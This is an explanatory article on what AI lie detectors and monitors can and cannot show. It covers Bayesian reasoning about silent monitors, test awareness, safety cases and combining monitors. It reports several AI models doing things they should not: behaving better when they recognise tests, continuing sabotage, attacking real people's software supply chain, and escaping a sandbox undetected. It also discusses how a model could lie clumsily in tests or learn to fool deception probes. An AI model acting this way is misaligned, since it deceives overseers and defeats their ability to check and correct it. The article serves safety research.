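*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in results from Liars' Bench, an earlier test collection. Detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of lie to another, particularly if the lie couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. Some of the labels may also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on one part of Liars' Bench, the results differed from 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If the check was right, even a perfect detector would score badly there.

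### How much does silence show?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, such as a willingness to sabotage certain work. The developer monitors the model during a month of testing, and no alarm occurs. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a fault:

P(fault | silence) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Here p is the earlier probability, c is the chance of an alarm during the month if the model has the fault, and a is the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If p is 10%, c is 50% and false alarms are negligible, the result is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. If the monitor can't detect this kind of fault, c is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

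| Chance of an alarm if the fault exists | Probability of the fault after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 9% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first column gives the chance that a faulty model triggers an alarm during the month. This can be lower than the monitor's detection rate, because a faulty model may not misbehave in that time. If it has a 10% chance of misbehaving and the monitor detects misbehaviour 90% of the time, the chance of an alarm is 9%. A month without an alarm then lowers the probability that the model is faulty only from 10% to 9.2%, despite the high detection rate.

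More time without an alarm is further evidence against a fault only if the monitor's misses are random. Suppose the probability of a fault starts at 10%, and the monitor has a separate 50% chance each month of exposing it. After ten months without an alarm, the probability of a fault is about 0.01%. Now suppose instead that half of the possible faults always raise an alarm in the first month and the other half never do. The probability falls to 5.3% after one month without an alarm and stays there. A confound can make a monitor permanently miss some faults in this way, so a developer can't treat a million sessions without an alarm as a million independent pieces of evidence.

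An alarm can be much more informative than silence. If c is 50% and the chance of a false alarm during the month is 1%, an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 85%. Few monitors have a false alarm rate that low, but investigators can check each alarm, whereas they have nothing to examine when the monitor stays silent.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, points out that a model which can both deceive and recognise tests may appear harmless until its developer deploys it. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. If it misbehaves in 1% of all test sessions, it misbehaves in 10% of the sessions it thinks are real. Its rate of misbehaviour in deployment could then be 10%, ten times the rate in tests.

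AISI found in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. After an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and called for more research on detecting test awareness and reducing its effects.

Anthropic's audits use interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness that a model may not express. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the internal evidence links the awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about Anthropic's published results, reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It mainly criticises Anthropic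 for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the measured rates by a little or by a factor of ten.

Test awareness can also distort a monitor's detection rate. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model could lie clumsily when it recognises that a lie detector is being tested, and save subtler lies for deployment. They know of no direct study of this. Even without such a strategy, a detector may detect deception less well in real scenarios than in the contrived ones used to test it.

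These doubts apply mainly to good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. The model may be wrong about whether the people it attacks are real.

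### What a safety argument can take from a monitor

A safety argument sets out a developer's reasons for believing that a model's risks are acceptable. A monitor can help by bounding how often a named behaviour occurs under stated conditions. Suppose testers stage 59 independent attempts by an agent to switch off its own logging, and the monitor flags all of them. The developer can then be 95% confident that the monitor detects at least 95% of attempts like these, by the same calculation that requires 59 harmless units to set a threshold.

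If 10,000 independent live sessions then pass without an alarm, the developer can conclude, again at 95% confidence, that such attempts occur in at most about 3 in 10,000 sessions. This assumes that live attempts resemble the staged ones and that neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Random audits of unflagged sessions can help check the first assumption.

The bound doesn't cover attempts to leak passwords, or attempts to disable the logs by a new method that the monitor can't detect. It also doesn't show that the model has good intentions. If a model would disable its logs only after gaining control of a particular server, and it hasn't yet had that chance, its record would be as clean as that of a model that would never disable them.

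Cooney and colleagues consider what a developer would need in order to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the company's control. If the developer starts from a probability of 10% and the monitor raises no alarm, the probability falls below 5% as long as the monitor had at least a 53% chance of raising an alarm on a model with this belief. Justifying the 53% is harder than calculating it, because nobody has an example of such a model.

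The developer would have to show that the test cases involved real lies, that the model didn't behave differently because it recognised the test, and that the testers had optimised for undetectable lies at least as strongly as ordinary training might by accident. The last condition is difficult to meet because testers usually have far less computing power than the teams that train leading models. Cooney and colleagues don't expect that anyone can make this argument with high confidence at present.

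Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates the likelihood of severe misalignment, meaning dangerous aims the developer didn't intend, from the likelihood that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers severe misalignment very unlikely to be both unknown and present across most situations. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is unknown and pervasive. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

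A monitor's tested detection rates are most relevant to the second kind of claim. They can support an argument that a particular sabotage attempt would probably fail, even if the developer is unsure whether the model would ever make one.

### The case for using them anyway

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector would justify confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider far out of reach. The weak hope is that it would be one of several tools for finding problems. A moderate signal is enough for that, even if the probe responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying, because investigators can follow up an alarm with other methods. They would need other methods in any case, because a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it and honestly deny having one.

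As text monitors become less effective, the case for a second source of evidence grows stronger. In a test with AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, a text monitor checked models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release model with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Nobody has reported whether an activation monitor would have caught the escapes that the text monitor missed.

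The value of adding another monitor depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. In the example with a 10% chance of a fault, suppose a text monitor and a probe each have a 50% chance of detecting it. When neither flags anything, the probability of a fault falls to 2.7% if their misses are independent, but only to 5.3%, the same as with one monitor, if they always miss the same faults.

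Jordan Taylor, who works on monitoring at AISI, personally thinks that investigators can currently usually find hidden goals that researchers have built into a model, if the model is aware of them. Investigators combine several methods, including some that use the model's internals. Taylor also thinks that current tests may be easy compared with what more capable models will present.

A developer can make a deception probe less useful by using its score to train the model. If training rewards the model when the probe's score is low, the model may learn to deceive less, or it may learn to deceive in ways that produce different activations. The score would fall in both cases. When OpenAI describes its own monitoring, it treats avoiding such incentives to hide or evade as a separate problem. A developer who keeps the probe out of training can still use its alarms to decide which sessions to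 investigate, but needs another way to correct the behaviour they reveal.
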